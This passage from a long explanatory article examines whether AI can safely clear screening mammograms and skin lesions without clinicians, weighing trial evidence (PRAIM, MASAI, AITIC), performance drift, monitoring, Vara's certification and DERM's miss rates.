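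However, a standard of 1 in 10,000 is stricter than the review rule requires for treatment plans. In the example, review is no longer worthwhile once errors fall below 3 in 1,000, and 1,000 plans without a harmful error would be enough to show that. In general, the number of such cases needed is about 3 × c × L / R, so it grows with the harm of an error and shrinks as review becomes more expensive. Collecting 1,000 plans is feasible for breast cancer, but for the rare cancer it would take ten years without a harmful error, during which both the treatments and the software would change.

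Even very large studies run short of cases once researchers divide the patients into groups. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI on images from 115,973 women. Five screening services of the NHS, Britain's public health service, had taken most of the images in 2015 and 2016. The researchers counted all cancers found within 39 months: 876 at the initial screen, 336 between screens and 789 at the next screen.

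The AI flagged 54.1% of these cancers, while the first human reader flagged 43.7%. Both figures look low because more than half of the cancers were found after screening, and some may not have been visible at the time. Of the cancers found at screening, the AI flagged 91.3%. Its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2% for the first reader, a difference within the researchers' noninferiority margin of five percentage points. In a simulation where the AI replaced the second reader, cancer detection rose by 17.7% and total reading time fell by 32%, but arbitration readings, which settle disagreements, rose by 60%.

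These are good results, but the AI read old images, and no woman was recalled because of it. It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers but marked the exact lesion in only 58% of those. Some of these women might have been recalled for more tests and given another all-clear.

The study couldn't establish noninferiority on sensitivity for some groups. Women of mixed ethnicity had only 21 cancers. In one group defined by local deprivation, the AI's sensitivity was seven percentage points higher than the first reader's, but the uncertainty was too large to establish noninferiority. Kelly and colleagues estimate that each group needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. A sample of that size can detect a difference of about five percentage points, but it is far too small to show that errors are as rare as 1 in 10,000.

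### The same software, eight years later

A clean record is also weak evidence of how a system will perform on new patients if conditions have changed since the test. Drift is a change in a system's performance when equipment, patients or practice change. Kelly and colleagues encountered it as soon as they used the AI outside the archive.

Between November 2023 and February 2024 the team ran the AI in a silent trial at 12 sites belonging to two London screening services. They recorded its output for 9,266 cases, but nobody used it in care. They had chosen the threshold for recall using images from around 2016. After about two weeks the AI was recommending recall two to three times as often as the first readers, so the team raised the threshold.

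| | AI, old threshold | First reader, same weeks | AI, new threshold | First reader, same weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. With the new threshold, the AI narrowly met that target at the first service and missed it by a wide margin at the second. If the AI had been the only reader under the old threshold, it would have recalled about 440 of 3,678 women, while the first readers wanted to recall about 175.

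The AI could still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before. Given one breast with cancer and one without, it would give the one with cancer the higher score about 98% of the time, on both the old images and the new ones. But the scores had shifted relative to the threshold, so the AI made different decisions. A hospital that monitored only how often the AI scored cancers higher, a standard measure of accuracy, would have missed the shift.

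Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes. The services had introduced a newer model of mammography machine, and even in the archive the AI recommended recall for 10.9% of women imaged on that model, against 6.3% on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women differed. The AI's scores also weren't perfectly calibrated as probabilities of cancer, which makes it harder to use one site's threshold at another.

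A smaller change, such as a software update to a mammography machine, can have a larger effect. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested Mia, a commercial product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past examinations from NHS Grampian in Scotland. With the vendor's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women. The vendor then calculated a threshold for the site, but the recall rate for each machine's images still jumped on the day its software was updated. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the update and between 24% and 39% afterwards, although the AI had not changed and the first reader's sensitivity and specificity hardly changed. Separate thresholds for images from before and after the update brought the overall rate down to 13.0%, still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%.

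*High Time for Pathology AI* calls deterioration over time a potential risk, not an inevitable one. It cites work by Vela and colleagues, who found deterioration in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The paper warns against reading that figure as the share of pathology tools that will get worse. In the British results, recalibration corrected most of the problem in Grampian and at one of the two London services, but only after someone had noticed it.

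### Missed cancers surface late

An excess of recalls is easy to notice because clinics fill up within weeks. If the scores in London had shifted downwards instead, a filter using them would have closed more mammograms, including some that showed cancer. The only immediate sign would have been a lighter workload.

A missed breast cancer comes to light when the woman finds a lump, has a scan for another reason or attends her next screen. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers among women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The median time from the clear screen to the diagnosis was 239 days, and the AI had marked the right place in only 3 cases. British women wait three years between screens, so Kelly and colleagues followed the women in the archive for 39 months. In the London trial they had no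 such outcomes after two weeks, so they used the recall rate instead. The recall rate can show that an AI flags too many women, but not whether it flags the women who have cancer.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates how this delay can affect a monitoring system. In the simulation, the share of a classifier's positive results that were correct fell slowly from 78% to below 70%. An alarm based on true outcomes went off soon after the decline began if the outcomes were available immediately, and several steps later if they took a week. With delays of months to years, which are realistic in mental health, it did not go off before the simulation ended. Alarms that used only the incoming data did not need outcomes, but they also gave false alarms and did not reliably warn of the decline.

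A rise in the error rate is harder to detect when errors are rare. A filter that clears 100,000 mammograms a year and misses one cancer per 10,000 mammograms will miss about 10 cancers a year. If drift raises the rate by half, it will miss about 15. But even at the original rate, chance would produce 15 or more misses in about one year out of twelve, so a programme might need several years of complete follow-up to be confident that the rate had changed.

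While radiologists still read every image, their disagreements with the AI provide an earlier warning, which is lost when they are taken out. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* makes this point about British plans for chest X-rays, and proposes that radiologists report a random selection of the images that the AI has called normal. This is sensible, but the sample size limits what it can detect. If radiologists reread 1,000 of these images and find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the error rate, which is thirty times the rate assumed for the mammogram filter. If they overlook half of the errors, the bound is about 6 in 1,000. Spot checks of this size will catch a serious failure, but not a gradual rise in very rare misses.

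Deming's criterion allows a manufacturer to stop inspecting only while it has another way to know that the process is stable. Some AI vendors, including Vara, offer monitoring for this purpose, but hospitals' own monitoring has often been thin. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study of people who manage medical AI, found that most institutions used ad hoc methods. One informatics specialist recalled that about five years earlier "we weren’t monitoring anything". *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes similar habits in radiology, where hospitals often rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of adverse events. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, argue that incident reports suit sudden failures but detect gradual decline poorly. A clinician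 who sees one late diagnosis cannot tell that it is part of a trend.

### One model at many sites

Radiologists have different weaknesses, so if one tends to overlook a certain kind of tumour, a second reader may spot it, and the harm is limited to the women whose images the first reads. Copies of the same AI model all share the same weaknesses. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, note that approved systems are usually locked, so they always give the same answer for the same image. Running the model a second time therefore adds no protection.

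Two participants in a Swedish interview study, *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, said that AI mistakes could be catastrophic because they would be systematic, whereas one radiologist who missed a few cancers in a day would do limited damage.

A shared model can start missing more cancers everywhere at once, even if on average it misses no more than radiologists do. If a manufacturer updates every mammography machine in a country, the AI's error rate may change for every woman screened there, and it may take two years for the change to show up in interval cancers. Models have declined on a national scale before. *From model failure to system harm* cites one that the US Veterans Health Administration used across the country, whose false positives increased over time while the share of its alerts that were correct fell.

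However, a developer can correct a shared error everywhere with a single update, which is faster than retraining a hundred radiologists. Sites that pool their data can also spot a problem sooner than any of them could alone. So the danger is greatest when many hospitals adopt the same model and each monitors it separately or not at all.

### Doctors' errors and the cost of waiting

Critics of this caution reply that clinicians also make errors and that people judge AI by a stricter standard. The second claim is well supported. Lenskjold and colleagues asked staff in a Copenhagen radiology department how often mistakes were acceptable in assessing knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. On average, the 44 people included in the analysis accepted an error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. The department's own software had erred in 13% of cases in an earlier test, about the same as human readers.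 *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* found that 64.1% of respondents wanted screening AI to outperform the average specialist, while 80.1% wanted the same of AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis. The higher demand on support tools is odd, because a specialist can catch their errors before they reach the patient.

A missed cancer does a woman the same harm whether a person or a program missed it, and L is the same in both cases. Shared errors and uncertain error rates are good reasons to demand more evidence from AI, but not to prefer a doctor known to miss more cancers.

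Radiologists miss some cancers even when two of them read each mammogram. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* (Duijm, van der Veer and colleagues, 2025) studied 901,133 double-read examinations in the southern Netherlands. Reviewers later judged that 992 cancers found at screening, and 345 found between screens (interval cancers), had been visible at the previous screen. That is about 15 missed cancers per 10,000 examinations. Five-year survival was 86.9% for women with missed interval cancers and 93.8% for those whose missed cancer was found at the next screen. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive, so the delay doesn't explain the whole difference.

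The Dutch figure of 15 per 10,000 covers all women, while the filter's 1 in 10,000 covers only the mammograms it closes, which look most clearly normal and have fewer cancers to miss. A fair comparison would use the same mammograms. Suppose radiologists working without AI would miss 3 cancers in every 10,000 of the mammograms the filter closes. With L = 10,000, the harm from their misses equals 3 minutes per mammogram and the reading takes 1 more, for a total of 4. The total for the filter alone is 1. If a radiologist reviews the filter's decisions and catches half of its errors, the total is 1.5. On these invented numbers, using the filter alone is the best choice and reading without AI is the worst.

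Human error affects the review rule in another way, because a reviewer can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. Let w be the share of cases that the reviewer spoils in this way, and D the average harm that patients suffer while they wait for the review. If a spoiled case does as much harm as an AI error, review is worthwhile when:

e × c × L > R + w × L + D

In the treatment example, review prevented 100 minutes' worth of harm and took 15 minutes. If the doctor spoils 1 plan in 200, that adds 50 minutes' worth of harm, and the net benefit falls from 85 minutes to 35. If the doctor spoils 1 in 100, the review does more harm than good. To judge its reviewers, a hospital therefore needs to know both the share c and how often they overrule the AI when it is right.

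The harm of waiting varies even more. In the London trial, the AI's result was ready a median of 17.7 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading came after 2.08 days. Two days make little difference to a healthy woman but could matter more to a patient with a fast-growing tumour. The hospital can shorten that patient's wait and still keep the review by using the AI to move her scan to the front of the queue. Where specialists are scarce, both R and D are larger, because each review takes a doctor away from more patients and the queue is longer. In the treatment example with 1 spoiled plan in 200, review remains worthwhile as long as waiting does the average patient less than 35 minutes' worth of harm. A check later the same day would probably meet that condition, but a six-week wait for a specialist might not.

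## Can AI clear screening mammograms alone?

Software can classify more than half of screening mammograms as normal, with very few cancers among them. It is less clear whether radiologists can stop reading those mammograms, because they still read them in all the main trials so far. Since September 2026, European screening programmes have been able to buy a product certified to report such mammograms without a radiologist, so they now have to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

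### How software chooses the mammograms to close

The software reports every examination that scores below a set threshold as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. A low score means that very few women with such scores had cancer in the old images the developer used to set the threshold, so a woman with a low score could still have cancer.

A higher operating point closes more mammograms and misses more cancers. A programme that checks only its filter's average error rate will close too many, because the average can hide how quickly the misses grow. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, with 6 cancers among the 60,000 lowest-scoring mammograms and another 7 among the next 10,000. If the software closes all 70,000, it misses 13 cancers, or 1.9 per 10,000. That is just under the rate at which a radiologist's review broke even in the earlier example, which was 1 in 5,000, or 2 per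 10,000. But the last 10,000 mammograms contain 7 cancers, more than three times the break-even rate, so radiologists should read those.

An operating point that works on one set of images may also fail on the next, as Kelly and colleagues found in London. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 studies of AI reading mammograms by itself. On average, a woman with cancer had an 89% chance of scoring higher than a woman without it, but the expected range for a new programme was 73% to 96%. They conclude that each programme has to test the software on its own patients before using it.

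*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes decision referral, in which software handles the examinations it is most certain about and refers the others to a radiologist. The software classifies mammograms below a lower operating point as normal. It treats those above an upper operating point as very suspicious and, as a safety net, warns a radiologist who has just judged one to be normal. According to Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads*, the team tested this on 1,193,197 past examinations, and the combination did better than either the software or the radiologists alone.

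The software's certainty is an imperfect guide to who should decide, though, because a radiologist may do even worse than the software on cases where the software is uncertain. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which appeared in 2023, addresses this with a second model. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that this model uses the first model's confidence score to determine whether to rely on the first model's prediction or hand the image to a clinician. Such a model needs records of how clinicians did on similar cases, and it can go out of date when the clinicians or the software change. The screening trials used the simpler method, with fixed operating points.

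### Trials with a radiologist on every mammogram

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in this group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers.

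*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, calculated from the paper's figures for sensitivity and interval cancers.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
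| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was the trial's main outcome, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed the noninferiority test. Lund University's announcement led with "12 per cent fewer" interval cancers, which correctly describes 82 cases against 93, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur in about four trials out of ten. A trial would need almost 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

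The announcement also mentions fewer large, invasive and aggressive interval cancers. The widest of these gaps was in aggressive subtypes, with 43 in the AI group and 59 in the other group. A gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in nine. All of these differences favour AI, which is encouraging, but they mostly come from counting the same few women in different ways.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant but is easy to misread. Radiologists found about 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in that group over the following two years. Random assignment should have put about as many cancers in each group, so without AI, most of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screen, later, or not at all. All of them raise the measured sensitivity, including any that are overdiagnosed. The next round of screening should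 help to show how many were overdiagnosed, because if the software mainly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group will have fewer cancers left to find.

Gommers, a doctoral student at Radboud University Medical Centre, told ecancer that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial was also limited to one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A less experienced radiologist reading alone might miss more of the cancers that the software scores low.

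ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested AI in place of the second radiologist for every woman. Its paired design compared both ways of reading on the same mammograms, using a commercial system from Lunit, according to AuntMinnie. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The recall rate was 4% lower with AI.

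Replacing a reader with AI saves less work than one might expect. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn that it may just move the work to the arbitration meeting, whereas triage consistently halves the radiologists' workload. Hovda and colleagues found that replacing one of the two readers of each mammogram in Norway would have a low to moderate effect on the total workload of the country's breast centres, where radiologists also examine women with symptoms. Because screening mammograms are quick to read, a programme that lets AI clear half of them won't free half its radiologists.

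AI support is already moving into routine use because of such results. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it, and *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports its use in the Danish Capital Region, Hungary and some clinics in the United States.

### What radiologists found in mammograms tagged normal

The German study PRAIM gave the software less authority than MASAI did, since two radiologists read every mammogram. But it is more informative about using AI as a filter, because the researchers recorded what radiologists found in the mammograms that the software tagged as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

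Vara's software used both parts of decision referral. It tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal, classed 1.5% as suspicious enough for the safety net, and left the rest untagged. If a radiologist called one of the suspicious mammograms normal, the software showed a warning and the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists could choose Vara's viewer or their usual one for each examination. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists submitted the report through Vara's viewer.

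After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The safety net led directly to 204 cancer diagnoses. The additional cancers included about 0.6 per 1,000 women that were ductal carcinoma in situ, which may never become dangerous, and 0.4 that were invasive. The increase in invasive cancers alone was not statistically significant.

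The adjustment matters a great deal here because easy mammograms ended up disproportionately in the AI group, which forced the researchers to abandon their original plan of analysis. Radiologists saw the "normal" tag in the worklist before choosing a viewer, and some read the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult cases, and because radiologists who had used different programs could not easily show each other their markings at the consensus meeting.

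Eisemann and colleagues gave most weight to examinations that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, given which radiologists read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. In the raw data, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, so the adjustment turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The AI group had more easy mammograms, so its higher raw rate must have come mostly from which radiologists chose to use the AI. The method went through several checks, including a placebo analysis that correctly found no effect. The result is believable, but it depends on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's does not. Vara funded the study, as MedTech Dive notes, and one of its co-founders, Stefan Bunk, is the second author.

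For a programme thinking of leaving mammograms unread, the tagged ones matter most. Both radiologists still read all 262,055 of them.

| Mammograms tagged normal | With AI support | Without AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus, per 10,000 | 519 | 509 |
| Recalled, per 10,000 | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsied, per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

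If nobody had read these mammograms, 45 of the 2,881 cancers in the study would have gone undetected at that screen. That is 1.6% of the cancers, or 1.7 per 10,000 closed mammograms. Because there were so few missed cancers, the true rate could be from about 1.3 to 2.3 per 10,000. But radiologists recalled 3,067 women to find those 45 cancers, so closing the mammograms would have spared 3,022 women a false alarm.

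We can use the review rule to weigh these against each other. If a missed cancer does 10,000 minutes' worth of harm, as assumed earlier, having two radiologists read a tagged mammogram prevents about 1.7 minutes' worth. In PRAIM they took an average of 39 seconds each, or 1.3 minutes together, so reading is just about worthwhile before counting false alarms. It does more harm than good if each false alarm does more than 36 minutes' worth of harm, which seems likely because a false alarm means another appointment and more imaging. If a missed cancer is twice as harmful as assumed, that threshold rises to about three hours. The case for closing these mammograms is therefore quite strong but not overwhelming, and it depends on how much worse one thinks a delayed cancer is than a false alarm.

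Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened in the AI group if the software had closed every tagged mammogram. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recall 15.0% lower. Most of the gain in detection comes from AI support on the other mammograms, including the safety net, so it is not evidence that closing mammograms finds cancers. The better comparison is with AI-supported reading of every mammogram, where detection was 17.6% higher than without AI. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, but tagged mammograms are quick to read, so the saving in reading time would have been closer to 45%.

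AI misses more cancers when it is set to clear more examinations alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) discusses a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues, who analysed 30,724 past examinations that used tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. They estimated that leaving low-risk examinations to AI could cut human reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The study's software and images differ from PRAIM's, so the results are only roughly comparable.

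### Did the "normal" tag make radiologists miss cancers?

Radiologists found cancer in mammograms tagged as normal almost twice as often without AI support as with it. At the rate without AI support, they would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20. This may be automation bias, with radiologists looking less carefully after seeing the tag. They read tagged mammograms in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for untagged ones. But normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

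Selection could produce the same gap. A radiologist who saw something worrying in a tagged mammogram had good reasons to finish the case in the usual viewer, which had better zoom and made it easier to share markings. If the second radiologist didn't use Vara's viewer either, any cancer would then count towards the control group.

The rest of the table doesn't fit either explanation very well. If radiologists were deferring to the tag or moving worrying cases to the other viewer, the AI group should have had fewer of these mammograms sent to consensus. But the consensus rates were almost equal, and recall was slightly higher with AI. The gap appears only in biopsies and cancers. Differences between the radiologists in each group may have hidden an effect on recall. Chance could also explain much of the gap in cancers, since a gap this wide would arise about one time in 20 if the true rates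 were the same.

For most of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, so the other had no tag to defer to. Deference could therefore have a larger effect when both see the tag. Even if deference explains the whole gap, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 they found because of the safety net.

Interval cancers could help settle this. If radiologists overlooked cancers because they trusted the tag, women with tagged mammograms in the AI group should later have more interval cancers than similar women in the control group. If worrying cases only moved from one group to the other, there should be no such excess.

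A programme also needs data on interval cancers to know the filter's real error rate. The 45 cancers include only those a radiologist noticed, and others will have escaped both the radiologists and the software. Those others affect how far a woman can trust an all-clear, though they are not a reason to keep the radiologists, who missed them too. They might also show that a lower operating point would catch more cancers. Eisemann and colleagues followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to record the cancers found at screening, and left interval cancers to an analysis after two to three years.

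### The Córdoba trial

AITIC, a trial in the Spanish city of Córdoba, came closer to testing a filter. The researchers applied two strategies to each of 31,301 women who had mammograms between March 2022 and January 2024. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each mammogram first. BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, which reproduces the trial's registration, defines a low probability of cancer as a score below 8. Mammograms with such scores counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the others with AI support.

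*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) gives the main results:

| | Partly autonomous strategy | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | 63.6% lower | – |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The rise in detection was statistically significant. The recall rate failed the noninferiority test, although Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reported that it had passed. The AI strategy found about 30 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women, or one more cancer for every seven additional recalls. That is about the same yield as the programme's ordinary recalls, so failing the test doesn't mean the extra recalls were wasteful. A country that already struggles to see recalled women quickly might still not want 15% more recalls.

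The extra recalls came from ordinary two-dimensional mammography, where recall rose by 1.3 percentage points and detection by 1.6 per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, both stayed about the same, while the workload fell by 65.5%. Radiologists in the AI strategy may have recalled more women because they knew they were reading only the more suspicious mammograms, and that about one in 50 of them came from a woman with cancer. But that was also true with tomosynthesis, so it can't be the whole explanation.

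The trial tested a "partially autonomous" strategy, but no woman depended on the AI alone for her all-clear. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, the trial had a single group of participants, and radiologists double-read every examination under the standard strategy. If the software gave a cancer a low score, the standard readers could still find it. This design was the ethical way to run a first trial, and it also reveals some of the software's mistakes straight away.

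ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. Only one of the two standard readers had noticed 10 of those 11, which suggests that they were hard to see. The counts differ by 43 cancers, but the published detection rates imply a difference of about 30. If all 11 were in the roughly 19,900 mammograms that the AI filter cleared on its own, it missed about 5.5 cancers per 10,000. That would be three times the rate in PRAIM, though some of the 11 may have been in mammograms that radiologists read and dismissed.

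The AI strategy also found 35% more carcinomas in situ and 10% more invasive cancers. This pattern is similar to PRAIM's and leaves the same uncertainty about overdiagnosis. The trial's three main outcomes were workload, detection and recall, none of which measures the cancers that both strategies missed. The trial covered one hospital district and one manufacturer's machines, and excluded women with breast implants or symptoms.

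Ciurescu and colleagues searched for studies published up to the end of 2025 and concluded that the evidence supports AI for triage and as a second reader, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. AITIC, published in March 2026, weakens that conclusion somewhat, at least for the clearest mammograms. ScreenPoint Medical notes that neither its European certificate nor its US clearance covers autonomous use of Transpara.

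### Vara's certificate

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced the first CE mark for software that clears screening mammograms alone. Companies need a CE mark to sell medical devices in the European Union, and Vara's is for Class IIb, a medium-to-high risk category. Under the permitted use, which Vara (2026) calls autonomous triage, at least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms.

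"At least one" allows more autonomy than anyone tested in PRAIM or AITIC. Vara already had a 2025 certificate for its software as an independent second reader. A programme that used both could let the software close 57% of its mammograms and have a single radiologist read the rest alongside the AI. Radiologists would then do about 430 readings for every 2,000 they do now. In both PRAIM's hypothetical scenario and AITIC, two radiologists read every mammogram that the software didn't close, and the good detection rates depend partly on that double reading.

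Vara attributes the certificate mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). ATMON sets the operating point for each site, then tracks changes in the mammography machines, software health, daily performance signals, and the site's detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. People oversee the system rather than approve each of its decisions. In its two announcements, Vara doesn't give the limits or report how often ATMON has correctly raised an alarm.

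ATMON should be good at detecting the kind of shift that Kelly and colleagues saw in London. A typical PRAIM site screened about 24,000 women a year, roughly 100 per working day. If the software there normally closes 57% of mammograms and begins to close 70%, the change will be noticeable within days. This is an advance on the informal monitoring that many hospitals rely on, because the response is automatic and doesn't require waiting for interval cancers.

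An increase in missed cancers will be much harder to notice if the software keeps closing the same share of mammograms. At PRAIM's rate, a filter at such a site would miss two or three cancers a year that radiologists would have found. If that number doubled, the site would find two or three fewer of its roughly 150 cancers a year. The detection rate could not reveal so small a change, because chance alone moves the yearly total by about 12 in either direction. Pooling data from many sites would help, and Vara's software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. Having radiologists read a random sample of closed mammograms would also help, but the sample would need to be large.

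Returning to full reading also requires enough radiologists. A site whose software had been clearing 57% of mammograms would have 2.3 times as many to read. If it had reduced its staff, it would have to either build up a backlog or keep using software that had just failed its checks. For this safeguard to work, a programme needs to keep some spare reading capacity, which reduces the saving.

There is less public evidence for the certified use than the announcements suggest. Vara cites PRAIM as an important basis for the certificate, but as The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading. Its only evidence on autonomous triage is the retrospective calculation and the 45 cancers in tagged mammograms, without interval cancers. The AI models also changed three times during the study, so the results cover several models and may not reflect the certified one's performance. The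 notified body, the organisation that assessed the device for its CE mark, may have seen more data, but Vara has not said which body it was.

Vara did not name any programme that had adopted autonomous triage when it announced the certificate. Its chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote that programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow", and were not meant to. He thinks the certificate gives the writers of screening guidelines something to assess and allows wider research on autonomous systems in real screening. In its screening guidelines, the European Commission still advises against replacing even one of the two radiologists with AI. Screening services also disagree on what the EU AI Act permits. Muñoz de la Parte, López Mintegi and colleagues, who tested AI for the Basque programme in *Validación y calibración de un sistema de inteligencia artificial*, read the Act as forbidding AI to act as the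 only reader, while Hovda and colleagues think it might eventually allow this for low-risk mammograms.

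## How far does AI decide alone in other cancer diagnoses?

Outside breast screening, AI has the most autonomy in diagnosing skin cancer. In parts of England, software discharges patients whose skin lesions it labels benign, without a dermatologist seeing them. Chest X-ray software has European certification to report normal films on its own. Pathologists still sign biopsy reports, and endoscopists still decide what to do about polyps. Software that acts alone usually rules out disease in a common, standardised kind of image, as the mammogram filters do.

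| | What the software may close alone | Who sees the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Lesions it labels benign | A dermatologist |
| Chest X-rays | Films it finds normal | A radiologist |
| Prostate biopsies | Nothing | A pathologist reads every case |
| Small bowel polyps | Nothing in ordinary practice, though specialists have proposed it | The endoscopist, and usually a pathologist |

### How DERM discharges a patient

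GPs in England urgently refer patients they suspect have skin cancer, and the hospital should diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days. Only about 6% of these patients have it, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. In 2023/24, 120,000 of the 650,000 people referred still had no answer after 28 days.

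DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, analyses photographs that trained staff take with a smartphone and a magnifying skin lens. It sorts each lesion into one of seven categories, from melanoma to benign, and chooses the more serious category if a lesion has features of two. If it classifies the lesion as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice to watch the lesion; if it classifies it as cancer or precancer, a dermatologist reviews the images and decides what to do.

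DERM can't assess about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway, including those under hair, on the palms or soles, or around the nails. Patients with these lesions also go to a dermatologist.

In February 2025, DERM's maker announced in *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system* that the device had received a European certificate in Class III, the highest risk class for medical devices. The class doesn't show whether the device or a clinician makes the decision. Industrial News' *DermaSensor secures CE mark for detection device* describes a handheld skin device in Class IIb that only informs a clinician. Vara's mammogram filter is also in Class IIb, but it closes cases alone.

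*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts use the AI, DERM, and that all 18 trusts in the South East are introducing it this autumn. Skin Analytics expects up to a third of urgent referrals there to end before a first outpatient appointment, although the press release containing this estimate also gives a figure of 40%.

### How often does DERM miss a cancer?

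Skin Analytics says DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out skin cancer. But 94% of the patients have no skin cancer, so discharging patients at random would be right 94% of the time.

NICE examined company data from NHS services that put DERM's sensitivity at 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. NICE also cites a real-world specificity of 42%. About 600 of every 10,000 people referred have cancer. At these rates, DERM would discharge 18 of those 600 along with 3,948 people without cancer, which is about 45 missed cancers per 10,000 discharges. This estimate ignores the lesions DERM can't assess. In PRAIM, the German mammography study, radiologists found 1.7 cancers per 10,000 mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

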